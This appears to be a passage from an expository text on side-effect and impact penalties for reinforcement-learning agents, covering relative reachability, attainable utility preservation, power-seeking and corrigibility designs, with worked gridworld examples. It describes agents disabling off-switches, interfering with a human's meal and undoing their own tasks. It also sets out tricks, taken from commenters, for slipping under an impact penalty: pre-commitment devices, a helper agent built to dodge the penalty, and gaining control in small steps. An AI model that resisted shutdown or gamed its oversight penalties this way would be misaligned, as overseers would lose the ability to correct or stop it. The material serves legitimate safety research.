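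These thresholds depend on which states are included in the average. MASA's *Sokoban*, a software version of the same room, numbers all 1,296 ways to place an agent and a box on a six-by-six grid, including placements inside walls. Averaging over all of them would make both penalties 21.6 times smaller, so the agent would take the long route only if β exceeded 17.5. A value of β that works for one description of a room may therefore be far too low for another.

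Krakovna and colleagues criticize unreachability because it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred more, but less than twice as much. In an appendix, they consider an agent that can break two vases, which gives four states. Breaking one vase puts half the states out of reach, and breaking both puts three quarters out of reach. In general, breaking k vases puts 1 − 1/2ᵏ of the states out of reach. With a hundred vases, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and just under 1 for breaking them all, so an agent with a good enough reason to break the first few has almost no reason to spare the rest.

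Another appendix contains a possible remedy. For large state spaces, Krakovna and colleagues define a version of reachability that gives partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. The credit is e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the two states. If each vase that is broken but should be intact adds 0.01 to the distance, the penalty is about 0.005 for breaking one vase and about 0.39 for breaking a hundred, nearly 80 times as much. But somebody has to choose the distance by deciding which differences matter, and a general penalty was supposed to avoid that kind of work.

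The two-vase example also separates relative reachability from measures that count options. Suppose vase 2 is broken in the baseline, but the agent has broken vase 1 instead. Two states are reachable either way, so a count of options shows no loss. Relative reachability gives a penalty of 1/4, because one particular state has become unreachable and gaining a different one doesn't cancel that loss. Krakovna and colleagues make the same objection to penalizing a fall in empowerment, an older measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. An agent that replaced a dish of sushi with a vase might keep the same empowerment, and there would then be no penalty for losing the sushi.

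### A dish that the agent won't let anyone eat

The starting state worked as a baseline for the box because only the agent could change anything. In 2017, Leike and colleagues had suggested comparing the world with a past state like this one, rather than with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. They worried that a comparison with inaction might lead the agent to avoid its task, or to finish the task and then put the world into the state that inaction would have produced.

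Krakovna and colleagues tested the starting state in a restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human. The belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and the human eats the dish when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 for reaching a goal square. It can get there by a route that leaves the sushi alone or by an equally long one that knocks the dish off the belt.

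Eating the dish is irreversible because no state that contains it can be reached afterward. Relative reachability penalizes the agent for this loss because those states were reachable at the start. The agent can avoid the penalty by stepping into the dish's square and taking the dish off the belt. Since the task reward is the same on both routes, even a small penalty is enough to make the agent deprive the human of a meal. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. It happens because a comparison with the starting state doesn't distinguish the agent's effects from other changes.

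The inaction baseline fixes this by using the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Doing nothing means repeatedly choosing a "noop" action, which has the same effect as switching the agent off for a step. The human eats the sushi in that imagined world too, so the agent isn't penalized for letting it happen in the real one.

### A vase that the agent puts back

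A second conveyor belt shows what goes wrong with the inaction baseline. It carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 for taking the vase off. The episode lasts 20 steps, and moving carries no penalty. People would want the agent to take the vase off and leave it off.

In the inaction baseline, the vase has broken. Once the agent has saved the vase, it needs a few more steps to reach states with a broken vase, because it would first have to put the vase back and wait. If that takes five steps and γ_r is 0.99, the reachability of those states falls from about 1 to 0.95. The agent incurs a penalty for this difference at every step while the vase stays off the belt. Putting the vase back makes the world match the baseline, and the agent keeps the 50 points it has already earned. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

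With γ_r = 1, the extra steps don't affect the penalty. After taking the vase off the belt, the agent can still put it back and let it break, so no states become unreachable, the penalty is zero, and there is nothing to offset. The problem returns in a variant that also penalizes gains in reachability, because saving the vase keeps many states reachable that inaction would have lost.

Krakovna and colleagues adapt the stepwise inaction baseline from work by Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli. This baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. The agent receives a penalty for taking the vase off the belt only at the step when it does so. From then on, the vase is safely off the belt in the baseline too, so putting it back no longer reduces the penalty.

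Comparing only the present moment would miss delayed damage, however. When the agent puts the vase back on the belt, the vase is still intact, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase has become part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues therefore imagine the agent doing nothing from each of the two states onwards and compare these futures, called rollouts, at every later step. The value of a state s becomes

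RV(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ V(sₖ),

where sₖ is the state after k further steps of inaction and V is the reachability of some particular state. Suppose the vase would break two steps after the agent put it back. With γ = 0.9 and γ_r = 1, the rollout value for a state with an intact vase is 0.19, compared with 1 if the vase had stayed off the belt. The agent pays for a loss of 0.81 in advance.

The baseline in all these penalties is only a point of comparison, and it can contain a broken vase that nobody wants. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also distinguishes a reference for measuring impact from a standard for judging how well an agent has performed.

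### Twenty-four penalties in three rooms

To separate the effects of these choices, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in all three environments with every combination of baseline and measure. Besides unreachability and relative reachability, they included attainable utility, which compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other reward functions. They also varied the discounting and whether gains counted as well as losses. This gave 24 penalties, excluding undiscounted attainable utility, which had trouble converging.

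The agents used tabular Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for each action in each state and improves it by trial and error. They explored less and less over 9,000 episodes, then acted without exploration for another 1,000. The program also estimated reachability from experience, treating any two different states as unreachable from each other until the agent's moves revealed a path between them. It used a perfect model of the environment to predict what would happen if the agent did nothing. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs and scaled them so that 1 is the best possible performance and 0 is the undesired behaviour.

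| Measure | Baseline | Leaves the sushi | Leaves the saved vase off the belt | Keeps the box out of the corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | None | Mostly (0.8) | Yes (0.98) | No |
| Unreachability | Starting state | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unreachability | Inaction | Yes | Only with γ_r = 1 | No |
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
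| Relative reachability | Inaction | Yes | Only with γ_r = 1 and no charge for gains | Yes |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Starting state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Inaction | Yes | No, or only some of the time | Yes |
| Attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The failures on the box come from the measure, and no choice of baseline fixes them. Interference and offsetting come from the baseline, although the measure can hide them. With unreachability as the measure and the starting state as the baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone only because the moving belt makes the starting state unreachable whatever the agent does, so the penalty is 1 at every step. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a summary of the experiments, describes this success as "arguably, for the wrong reason".

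A failure in the table is stronger evidence than a success. For every penalty in every environment, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the highest average hidden score over the last 100 episodes. A "no" means that none of the eight values worked, while a "yes" means that somebody who already knew which side effects to look for could find a value that did. Designers outside the laboratory would have to choose β without the hidden score, and if they had it, they could use it as the reward.

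Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that designers often start with a high β and lower it until the agent does something useful. If the range of good values is narrow, one reduction can take the agent straight from doing nothing to causing damage. The box room has a wide range, from 0.81 to 77 in the count above, but other environments may not. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed weight on an attainable-utility penalty with one that adjusts during use, and gives formal guarantees about how often violations occur.

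The exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of states grows, because it compares every pair of states. The box room has 3,600 pairs. The corridor with 20 breakable objects has about a trillion, even ignoring the robot's position. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead and giving more weight to states that people value.

### When doing nothing is a bad comparison

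The stepwise baseline passed every test in the table when combined with relative reachability or attainable utility, but it removes the incentive for good offsetting along with bad. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With rollouts, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. Closing the door would save the vase but wouldn't reverse the penalty, so the agent has no reason to spend a step on it. With the ordinary inaction baseline, the agent would keep being penalized for a broken vase, so it would close the door.

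The agent that closes the door and the agent that puts the vase back on the belt are both undoing their own effects. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, but keeping the vase intact was the purpose of the task. None of the baselines contains that information. Krakovna and other co-authors later proposed keeping the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains done, so that it no longer gains by undoing the task. Lindner and colleagues object that some tasks have no clear point of completion, and that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting might lead the agent to ignore side effects. An agent that keeps collecting reward after finishing would also have a new reason to prevent anyone from switching it off.

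Inaction isn't always safe either. A car on a winding road will crash if its driver does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues note that the crash then becomes the default outcome, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better baseline, but designers have to specify it for that particular task. Lindner and colleagues add that in chaotic surroundings, almost any action leads to a very different world than doing nothing would. A high β then stops the agent from acting at all, while a low β allows real damage as well as harmless changes.

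### Paying for states that the agent doesn't need

In the building with the chute, dropping into the basement puts three of the four places out of reach, so the relative reachability penalty is 3/4 with the landing as the baseline and γ_r = 1. Dropping was also the wrong choice for a patient robot in 3/4 of the arrangements of rewards (18 of 24). The two figures agree because the drop is a mistake exactly when the highest reward is in one of the lost places. The same holds in any deterministic environment where the agent can initially reach every state and can stay in any of them.

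So the penalty applies under every reward function, even though losing access to states lowers the achievable reward under only some of them. If the basement has the highest reward, a patient robot without a penalty drops down the chute and loses nothing it wanted. With a penalty, its score is reduced for losing access to three places that it would never have visited, and if β is high enough it stays upstairs with a lower reward. The penalty protects the box in the same way, since an agent rewarded only for reaching the goal has no use for the 50 states that it loses by pushing the box down. Raising β therefore helps protect the box, while raising the discount rate wouldn't.

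When few states are lost, the penalty is small even if someone cares about them a lot. If the chute led to fifty connected rooms, the drop would put only 3 of 53 places out of reach, and the office upstairs would count for no more than any room below. Lindner and colleagues make a related objection with the example of a chemical plant, where the penalty depends on the mass of waste released. The agent prefers releasing a little toxic waste to releasing a larger amount of harmless waste, and adjusting β can't reverse that preference.

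The undiscounted measure also does not penalize harm that the agent could undo. Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2021), in *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators*, note that an agent penalized only for irreversible effects may repeat reversible ones indefinitely. A robot that parked a movable box in a doorway would receive no penalty for leaving it there, because it could always move the box away. Discounting penalizes the extra steps needed to move the box, but it also penalizes ordinary movement and, with the inaction baseline, leads the agent to put the vase back on the belt.

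The sushi example shows the opposite error, where the agent protects a state nobody asked it to protect. Without a penalty, the agent leaves the dish alone in most runs because it earns no extra reward by touching it. Adding a relative reachability penalty with the starting state as the baseline gives the agent a reason to keep the dish uneaten, and the agent's scaled performance falls from 0.8 to 0.

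## Attainable utility preservation and the off-switch

A relative reachability penalty ignores every state that becomes easier to reach. An agent that blocks its own shutdown keeps almost every state within reach, so the penalty gives it no reason to let the shutdown happen. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an agent for becoming more able to pursue various goals as well as less able. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli set out AUP in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), and it led Turner to study POWER.

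### What the penalty measures

Designers give the agent a task reward R and n auxiliary reward functions. The agent never collects the auxiliary rewards. For each one, it only estimates the best return it could get if it took a certain action now and then devoted itself to that reward. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for this estimate and ∅ for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes

R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

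where λ is the weight of the penalty. Turner also uses a version with a sum in place of the average. Designers can divide the penalty by that of some mild action, or by the total that the agent could attain across the auxiliary set, so that λ doesn't depend on the units of reward.

Suppose there are four auxiliary rewards in the building with the chute, each giving 1 per step in one place and 0 elsewhere. The table shows what a robot on the landing could attain at γ = 0.9.

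| Place that pays 1 | Do nothing | Walk to the passage | Drop down the chute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | 10 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Passage | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Office | 7.29 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Basement | 8.1 | 7.29 | 9 |
| **Penalty at λ = 1** | 0 | 0.86 | 6.32 |

Even the walk has a small penalty, because it takes the robot one step closer to some places and one step further from others. At γ = 0.99, the penalty is about 0.99 for this reversible step and about 74 for the irreversible one. The gap grows as γ increases.

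### Why unrelated rewards can protect things

In the first experiments, the auxiliary rewards were random numbers assigned to states, which contain no information about what people want. On AXRP, Turner offered the intuition that they might still help because an agent's abilities tend to rise and fall together. A dead agent can't do either of two unrelated tasks, and a faster agent can probably do both better. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* reports that AUP tends to preserve the ability to pursue the correct reward even when the auxiliary set doesn't include it.

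In the box room, for example, the agent can reach 60 states before it pushes the box, but only 10 after pushing it into the lower corner. If an auxiliary reward assigns a different random number to each state, regardless of where the box is, the highest number is among the 50 lost states with probability 5/6. With five such rewards, the chance that every reward's best state remains reachable is only 1 in 7,776.

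The size of the loss matters too. For a very patient agent and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, pushing the box into the corner lowers the best attainable reward per step by an average of 0.075, while pushing it to the right lowers it by 0.004. The first loss is about 17 times the second, whereas the relative reachability penalty was about four times as large for the corner push as for the push to the right.

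Auxiliary rewards that assign a random number to each state work much less well when there are many states. In the corridor with 20 breakable objects, breaking one object makes half of the roughly one million combinations unreachable. The best of half a million random numbers is almost as high as the best of a million, so the highest attainable reward falls by only about one millionth on average. If an auxiliary reward depends only on whether one particular object is intact, breaking that object lowers the highest attainable reward by 1/6 on average. The auxiliary rewards have to depend on the kinds of things people care about, though they needn't favour the same outcomes people do.

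AXRP host Daniel Filan raised this problem with the example of a gas, whose side effects nobody would want to measure by the position of every molecule. Turner answered that auxiliary rewards should have the same format as the useful part of the task reward, which would probably describe the world in terms of objects. Designers therefore still have to decide which differences matter, as they do when they choose a distance between states for relative reachability.

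A poor choice of auxiliary goals can leave almost any side effect unpenalised. In 2018, Turner introduced AUP in an online post under the name TurnTrout, and one commenter imagined auxiliary goals that depend only on human behaviour. An agent could then kill everybody and replace them with robots that behave as people would have, without changing how well it could pursue any of those goals.

The 2018 version tried to avoid such gaps by including every computable utility function over the agent's history. Turner proved that if an action changes how well the agent can pursue its own goal, it also changes how well the agent can pursue at least one other goal. A commenter found the proof unclear but thought such a function would be easy to construct by hand. Either way, the theorem offers little protection, because one function in a vast set may add almost nothing to the average.

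### Losses, gains and POWER

We can state the link to option preservation exactly by separating gains from losses. For a given action, let G be the average gain in attainable return over the auxiliary rewards, counting each loss as zero, and let L be the average loss, counting each gain as zero. Then:

- a loss-only penalty is λL
- the AUP penalty is λ(L + G)
- the average attainable return changes by G − L.

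If designers draw every state's auxiliary reward independently from the same distribution, the expected value of G − L is γ²/(1 − γ) times the difference in POWER between the state that follows the action and the state that follows doing nothing. Penalizing L therefore discourages the agent from giving up POWER, which reinforces the general tendency to keep options open, while penalizing G works against that tendency by discouraging the agent from gaining POWER.

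The AUP penalty can also be large when POWER doesn't change. If the agent trades access to one room for access to a similar one, G and L are equal and cancel in the change in POWER, but the penalty adds them.

The two kinds of penalty differ completely in the case of shutdown. Suppose people are about to switch an agent off, and it can either do nothing or block the switch. Turner considers an auxiliary reward, R_on, for staying on. Let the attainable value of R_on be 0 if the agent does nothing and 1 if it blocks the switch.

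| | Attainable value of R_on | Loss-only penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Block the switch | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If blocking the switch lets the agent finish a task worth 5 points, an agent with the loss-only penalty blocks the switch no matter how high λ is. An agent with the absolute penalty lets people switch it off whenever λ is above 5.

AUP favours whatever would happen by default, so the absolute penalty doesn't give the agent a preference for being off. If nobody is going to switch the agent off, doing nothing leaves R_on at 1, and switching itself off has a penalty of 1 under either measure. A commenter on the 2018 post asked whether an agent would have a higher penalty for seizing control or for letting people put it in a box. Turner replied that seizing control would, provided that the agent would end up in the box if it did nothing.

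Another commenter pointed out that the agent can't tell from these values why something is about to stop it. The off-switch could be a supervisor's instruction, which the agent should respect, or an ordinary obstacle, which it should remove. Blocking either one raises the agent's abilities by the same amount.

### Five small tests

Turner's thesis reports tests in five gridworlds, small levels where the agent moves one square at a time or does nothing. Three are versions of the box room, the belt with the sushi and the belt with the vase. In another, the agent should reach its goal without bumping into a person who paces back and forth. In the last, an off-switch shuts the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps. The agent can't reach its goal without disabling the switch, so it should shut down and miss the goal.

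The full AUP penalty used the stepwise inaction baseline, with inaction rollouts that lasted until the episode ended. Turner changed one part of the design at a time to see which parts mattered. One agent learned the auxiliary values by trial and error and didn't use rollouts.

The agent with no penalty pushed the box into the corner, bumped into the person and disabled the off-switch. Every version of AUP avoided the first two side effects, but results on the other three levels were mixed.

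| Penalty | Leaves the off-switch alone | Leaves the saved vase off the belt | Leaves the sushi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Full AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP on losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP compared with the starting state | No | Yes | No |
| AUP compared with inaction since the start | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP without rollouts | No | Yes | Yes |

The loss-only agent differed from the full version only in ignoring gains, so its failure is good evidence that the penalty on gains keeps the agent from disabling the switch. Relative reachability, which also ignores gains, failed this test too. With the starting state as the baseline, the penalty gives the agent a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can do less once it is off than it could at the start. Rollouts help because shutdown comes after a delay. An agent that has waited one step may still have time to disable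 the switch, so its abilities differ little from those of an agent that has already disabled it unless the comparison covers a longer wait.

Turner told AXRP that AUP let the agent shut down at many penalty settings. But shutdown was the default in this level, so the test doesn't show whether the agent was deferring to an operator or leaving the default course of events alone. Turner thought AUP could help people keep the physical ability to switch an agent off, but he wouldn't call a capable AUP agent corrigible. An agent might also persuade people not to use the switch, and he expected AUP to prevent this only where the agent would do it to gain power.

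### The catastrophic convergence conjecture

Turner once hoped that a penalty on gains could prevent outcomes much worse than a broken vase. According to Goodhart's law, if you optimize a stand-in for your real goal, you should expect to do worse on that goal. Turner told AXRP that the law didn't explain why an AI system with a slightly wrong goal would kill people instead of just disappointing them, and that he saw power-seeking as a large part of the answer.

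*The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (TurnTrout, 2020) proposes that "unaligned goals tend to have catastrophe-inducing optimal policies because of power-seeking incentives." A catastrophe here is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. A goal is aligned if people would approve of every policy that is optimal for it and stays optimal as the agent becomes more patient.

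Turner bases the conjecture on two claims. The first is that as long as people keep control over the future, they can still achieve much of what they value, so no catastrophe has happened yet. The second is that an agent would realistically have reason to take that control only to pursue its own goal more effectively. He illustrates the conflict with two agents, Ogre and Giant, each rewarded for its own power. Although their reward functions are identical, they compete because each could do more with the other's resources.

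He also lists exceptions, which he conjectures are unusual. An agent with an unaligned goal causes no catastrophe if its best policy is to do nothing. An agent that values harming people would cause a catastrophe for its own sake, and an AI system that mismanaged a power grid might start a nuclear war without gaining anything.

If it is true, designers could leave the agent's goal imperfect and penalize it for gaining power. The agent would then have no incentive to take control from people, even though nobody had told it what people value. Penalizing the agent only for losing abilities wouldn't help, because its abilities increase as it takes control.

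Joe Collman, commenting on the post, objected that this conclusion needs a stronger premise than the conjecture as worded. He compared the conjecture to the claim that people teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen. That claim is true, but giving them oxygen wouldn't save them, because other things on the moon would also kill them. Turner had explained elsewhere that he meant the stronger claim that if a goal isn't evil and its optimal policy is catastrophic, then power-seeking is the reason. Collman suggested making that the official version.

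The stronger version still doesn't show that AUP would work. The penalty only reduces the agent's reward, so an agent that values control highly enough would seek it anyway. The theorems about POWER don't establish the conjecture either, because they don't cover how an agent's policy affects everyone else.

### What doing nothing leaves out

AUP compares every action with doing nothing, but doing nothing isn't always possible. In Turner's tree, for example, the agent has to choose a branch at every step. Turner told AXRP that such penalties would also have a lot of trouble when an agent must quickly make an irreversible choice that depends on what people really want. One reader of the conjecture post gave the example of a system for deflecting asteroids, where inaction at the wrong moment could be catastrophic.

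Turner considered other defaults. In 2018 he imagined an agent whose default was to press a button asking its engineers to inspect its plan, then wait a month or two. If the engineers would shut it down after seeing the plan, its abilities in that imagined future would be very low, and the penalty would reflect this. For small environments where the main danger is breaking things, he suggested comparing each action with whatever would preserve the most power. This comparison would protect the box but also give the agent a reason to keep the sushi on the belt. He warned against using it in the real world.

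The penalty on gains also worsens the open-door problem. Suppose an auxiliary reward is worth 1 if a vase survives and 0 if the wind breaks it. Opening the front door lowers the imagined value from 1 to 0, for a penalty of 1. Closing it raises the value back to 1, for another penalty of 1. A loss-only penalty would apply only when the door is opened.

### Small steps and helpers

Because AUP makes a fresh comparison at every step, an agent can gain a great deal of power while paying very little. Suppose it needs 100 steps to take control of its surroundings, and a single auxiliary reward pays 1 when it succeeds. With k steps left, continuing makes the attainable value γᵏ, and pausing for one step makes it γᵏ⁺¹. The penalty at λ = 1 is the difference, γᵏ(1 − γ), and over all 100 steps it adds up to

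γ(1 − γ¹⁰⁰).

The penalty is 0.63 at γ = 0.99, 0.10 at γ = 0.999 and 0.01 at γ = 0.9999. A very patient agent incurs almost no penalty because it could have taken control all along, and each pause would only have delayed it slightly.

A commenter on the TurnTrout post described a trick that removes even this small penalty. The agent first builds a device that will delay it by one step unless it does nothing at least once during the next 100 steps. It then loses one step whether it pauses now or continues with its plan and is delayed later. Either way it takes control after 101 steps, so doing nothing and continuing leave it with the same abilities at every point.

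Another comment described how an agent could avoid most of the penalty by building a helper. Suppose there are only three possible goals, A, B and R. The agent's own goal is R, which is so complicated that it adds almost nothing to the penalty. The agent can fully achieve A and can't affect B. It builds a powerful second agent that pursues R, will switch to A if asked, and will never help with B. The first agent can still achieve A and still can't affect B, so the penalty is close to zero even though a powerful agent is now pursuing R. According to the 2018 post, creating a powerful successor would be penalized about as much as becoming powerful. That is true if the successor would obey any request, but the agent can build one that obeys only the requests that keep the penalty low.

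Turner later proposed penalizing the agent for becoming better able to achieve its own goal. This penalty would apply to the helper in this example, because the helper makes R much easier to achieve. But it would no longer discourage breaking the vase in the corridor, because an agent rewarded for arriving can arrive just as well after breaking it. By the time of his AXRP interview, Turner doubted that utility maximization allowed a clean way to stop an agent from wanting power.

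### Can the agent still do anything useful?

One commenter on the 2018 post pointed out that a penalty fixed at 1.01 for every action would satisfy nearly all of the requirements Turner had set for an impact measure, but an agent with that penalty might never act. The commenter also gave a less artificial example, in which every useful action makes people slightly more likely to switch the agent off. Each of these actions lowers the agent's expected abilities, so the agent may avoid them all.

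In 2021, Turner told the AXRP podcast that even if λ perfectly controlled how much impact an agent could have, competing companies would each be tempted to allow a little more, and he expected somebody to go too far. He also noted that a well-designed penalty doesn't ensure that training produces an agent that cares about it.

### AUP as one of five ranked objectives

Nayebi (2026), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses AUP as one part of a larger design. An assistant can act at once and disable its off-switch, wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off. Neither of them can see the full state of the world. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five terms, with the largest weight on the first:

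1. **Deference:** 1 for waiting, and −1 for acting at once or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch:** a penalty for any change in the probability that the off-switch works, compared with doing nothing.
3. **Truthfulness:** 1 if all its messages are true, and −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** an AUP penalty.
5. **The task:** an ordinary reward between −B and B.

The AUP term is still an average of absolute differences, but the assistant calculates it from its beliefs about the hidden state. For each auxiliary function, it compares the value it expects after its action with the value it expects after doing nothing. One of these functions can be the probability that something other than the assistant could still trigger the shutdown, and another can be whether the assistant's values and weights remain unchanged.

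The weights α₁ to α₅ must be far enough apart that no amount of task reward makes up for a breach of a higher objective. For low impact, the condition is α₄ > 2Bα₅/c, where c is the smallest impact the design must rule out. With B = 1 and c = 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy all of Nayebi's conditions. He proves that under these conditions, every optimal assistant in a single round waits for approval, leaves the switch as it is, tells the truth, has an AUP penalty of zero, and pursues the task only within those limits.

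This assistant accepts shutdown mainly because the first objective rewards it for waiting, so the result is little evidence of whether AUP alone could protect an off-switch. The ranking stops a large task reward from outweighing the impact penalty, as it could with a single λ. But it also prevents any benefit, however large, from justifying an impact of c or more. How useful the assistant can be therefore depends heavily on which auxiliary functions the designers choose.

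Nayebi's multi-round version of the game requires any helper agent the assistant creates to inherit all five objectives. If someone tampers with an agent's objectives, no general procedure can decide whether it will ever break the rules, but checking a limited number of steps is feasible. Nayebi doesn't present the framework as ready to use with current language models.

His theorem for many rounds also limits the probability of failure when the assistant has learned its objectives imperfectly, but the theorem applies only to extremely impatient assistants. It requires three safety margins to be larger than

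2γ/(1 − γ) · (α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅).

One of these margins is always smaller than α₄. Since α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights, the sum in brackets is larger than 4α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which requires γ < 1/9. The incentive to avoid shutdown, however, is strongest for agents with γ close to 1.

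## An agent that expects unknown future tasks

The auxiliary rewards in AUP need not correspond to anything people will ever want. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, by Krakovna, Ngo and three colleagues at DeepMind, proposes a more practical reason for an agent to keep its abilities. People may want it to do another task in the same environment, which nobody will have reset. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can't put flowers in it later.

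### How likely must the flowers be?

At γ = 0.9, the shortcut through the vase in the corridor returns 0.81 and the detour returns 0.656, so breaking the vase increases the return by 0.154. Suppose the robot will receive a second task after it arrives, with an undiscounted reward of 1, and that this task requires an intact vase with probability p. The expected return is now 0.656 + p if the robot spares the vase and 0.81 if it breaks it, so sparing the vase is optimal when p exceeds 0.154. Tasks that don't involve the vase add the same amount to both returns, so they don't affect the comparison.

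A more patient robot will take the detour for a smaller chance of needing the vase. At γ = 0.99, the shortcut saves only 0.019, so a 2% chance is enough.

This robot values an intact vase only to the extent that a later task may use it. If p is 0, the robot takes the shortcut at every discount rate, even though doing so permanently cuts off its access to half of the states.

### The future-task reward

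The researchers add an auxiliary reward to the task reward at each step:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ\*(s).

Here F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i, and Vᵢ\*(s) is the best return the agent could get on that task from state s. Each future task gives a reward of 1 for reaching one particular goal state, so Vᵢ\*(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps to the goal. This is the reachability of the goal state, as defined for relative reachability. The weight β sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one.

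The factor D(s) accounts for when the next task arrives. It is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because the researchers interpret γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step.

To apply the formula to the corridor, we assume that every state is an equally likely goal and ignore the few steps that a later task would take. The robot can reach every goal while the vase is intact, but only half of them once it is broken. The shortcut breaks the vase at the first step, which lowers the total auxiliary reward by 0.9 × 0.5 × β. This is more than the 0.154 the shortcut saves if β is above about 0.34.

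Real tasks are often more complicated than reaching one state, but the researchers expect simple goals to cover most of them, because an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also do a task that requires both.

### Why a reward for reversibility fails

A common alternative rewards the agent for staying able to return to its starting state. This is the same formula with returning to the start as the only possible future task.

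Like the unreachability penalty in the box room, this reward fails when the current task requires an irreversible action. An agent that has to make an omelette loses the whole reversibility reward when it breaks the first egg, so setting the kitchen on fire would not reduce that reward any further. An agent rewarded for being able to do a range of future tasks would still lose more from the fire, because a burnt kitchen rules out far more of those tasks than a broken egg does.

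*When to Ask for Help* (2022), a paper on agents that train with little human intervention, uses a stricter rule. Once the agent reaches an irreversible state, it receives less than the lowest reward the task can give from then on. In deterministic environments, any action that leads to a reversible state then has a higher value than any action that leads to an irreversible one. This is useful if the task never requires an irreversible step, but an agent under this rule would never make the omelette, because it would not receive the reward for the finished dish.

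### Keeping the sushi for later

Rewarding the agent for future tasks also gives it a reason to interfere with changes it didn't cause. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* shows this with two states, which we can think of as a full plate of sushi and an empty one. The agent starts with the full plate, and nobody can refill it once it's empty. At each step, the agent can let a human eat the sushi, which is the default, or stop the human from eating it.

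Let F(full) be the probability that the next task requires the full plate, and F(empty) the probability that it requires the empty one. If the agent lets the human eat, its auxiliary return after the first step is γβF(empty). If it protects the sushi forever, the return is γβ(F(full) + γF(empty)), because it could still empty the plate one step after being asked. So the agent interferes whenever

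F(full) > (1 − γ)F(empty).

With only these two tasks, a 9.1% chance of needing the full plate is enough at γ = 0.9, and a 1% chance is enough at γ = 0.99. A higher γ therefore makes the agent more likely to deprive somebody of a meal, even though it helped protect the vase in the earlier example.

To prevent this, the researchers compare the agent with a reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. When a future task arrives, both agents head for its goal, and whichever arrives first waits for the other. The agent is rewarded only when both have arrived, so the value of task i becomes the expected value of

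γ^max(N, N′),

where N and N′ are the numbers of steps that the agent and the reference agent need. In a deterministic environment, this is the smaller of the two agents' values for the task. The agent loses reward if it is worse prepared than the reference agent, but gains nothing by being better prepared.

The reference agent in the restaurant has an empty plate, so it can never complete a task that requires a full one. Protecting the sushi for such a task therefore brings no reward.

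| | No baseline | With the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Let the human eat | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Protect the sushi forever | 0.855 | 0.405 |

*Auxiliary return after the first step, with γ = 0.9, β = 1 and both tasks equally likely.*

The researchers prove that in any deterministic environment, no policy earns more auxiliary reward than the baseline policy. The larger of N and N′ is never less than N′, so the agent's value for a task is never higher than the value the reference agent would get on its own. An agent that follows the baseline policy matches the reference agent at every step, so it gets exactly that value.

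The proof doesn't cover chance events. Suppose the agent is in a room with a vase, and there is a 10% chance that a human walks in and knocks it over. The agent shouldn't stop the human, but it shouldn't break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. If the human does walk in and the comparison averages over what might have happened, the reference agent still has an intact vase 90% of the time. Saving the vase then earns the agent 90% of the reward for tasks that need it, while letting it fall earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to interfere. A better comparison would use what would have happened on this occasion. A simulator can find this out by replaying the same random events, but the researchers don't know how to do it outside a simulator.

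In deterministic environments, the version with a baseline creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so it too gives the agent almost no reason to let people switch it off.

### Results in five small rooms

The researchers tested these rewards in five gridworlds. In three of them, the agent had to avoid taking the sushi, breaking a vase on the shortest path, or pushing a box into a corner. The other two, called Soko-coin, contained two or three coins and the same number of boxes. The coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task requires irreversible actions. The agent can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places where it can't retrieve them.

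Some agents learned a separate value for each pair of state and goal. Others used a small neural network to estimate these values. Both kinds estimated the auxiliary reward from a sample of ten possible future tasks.

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
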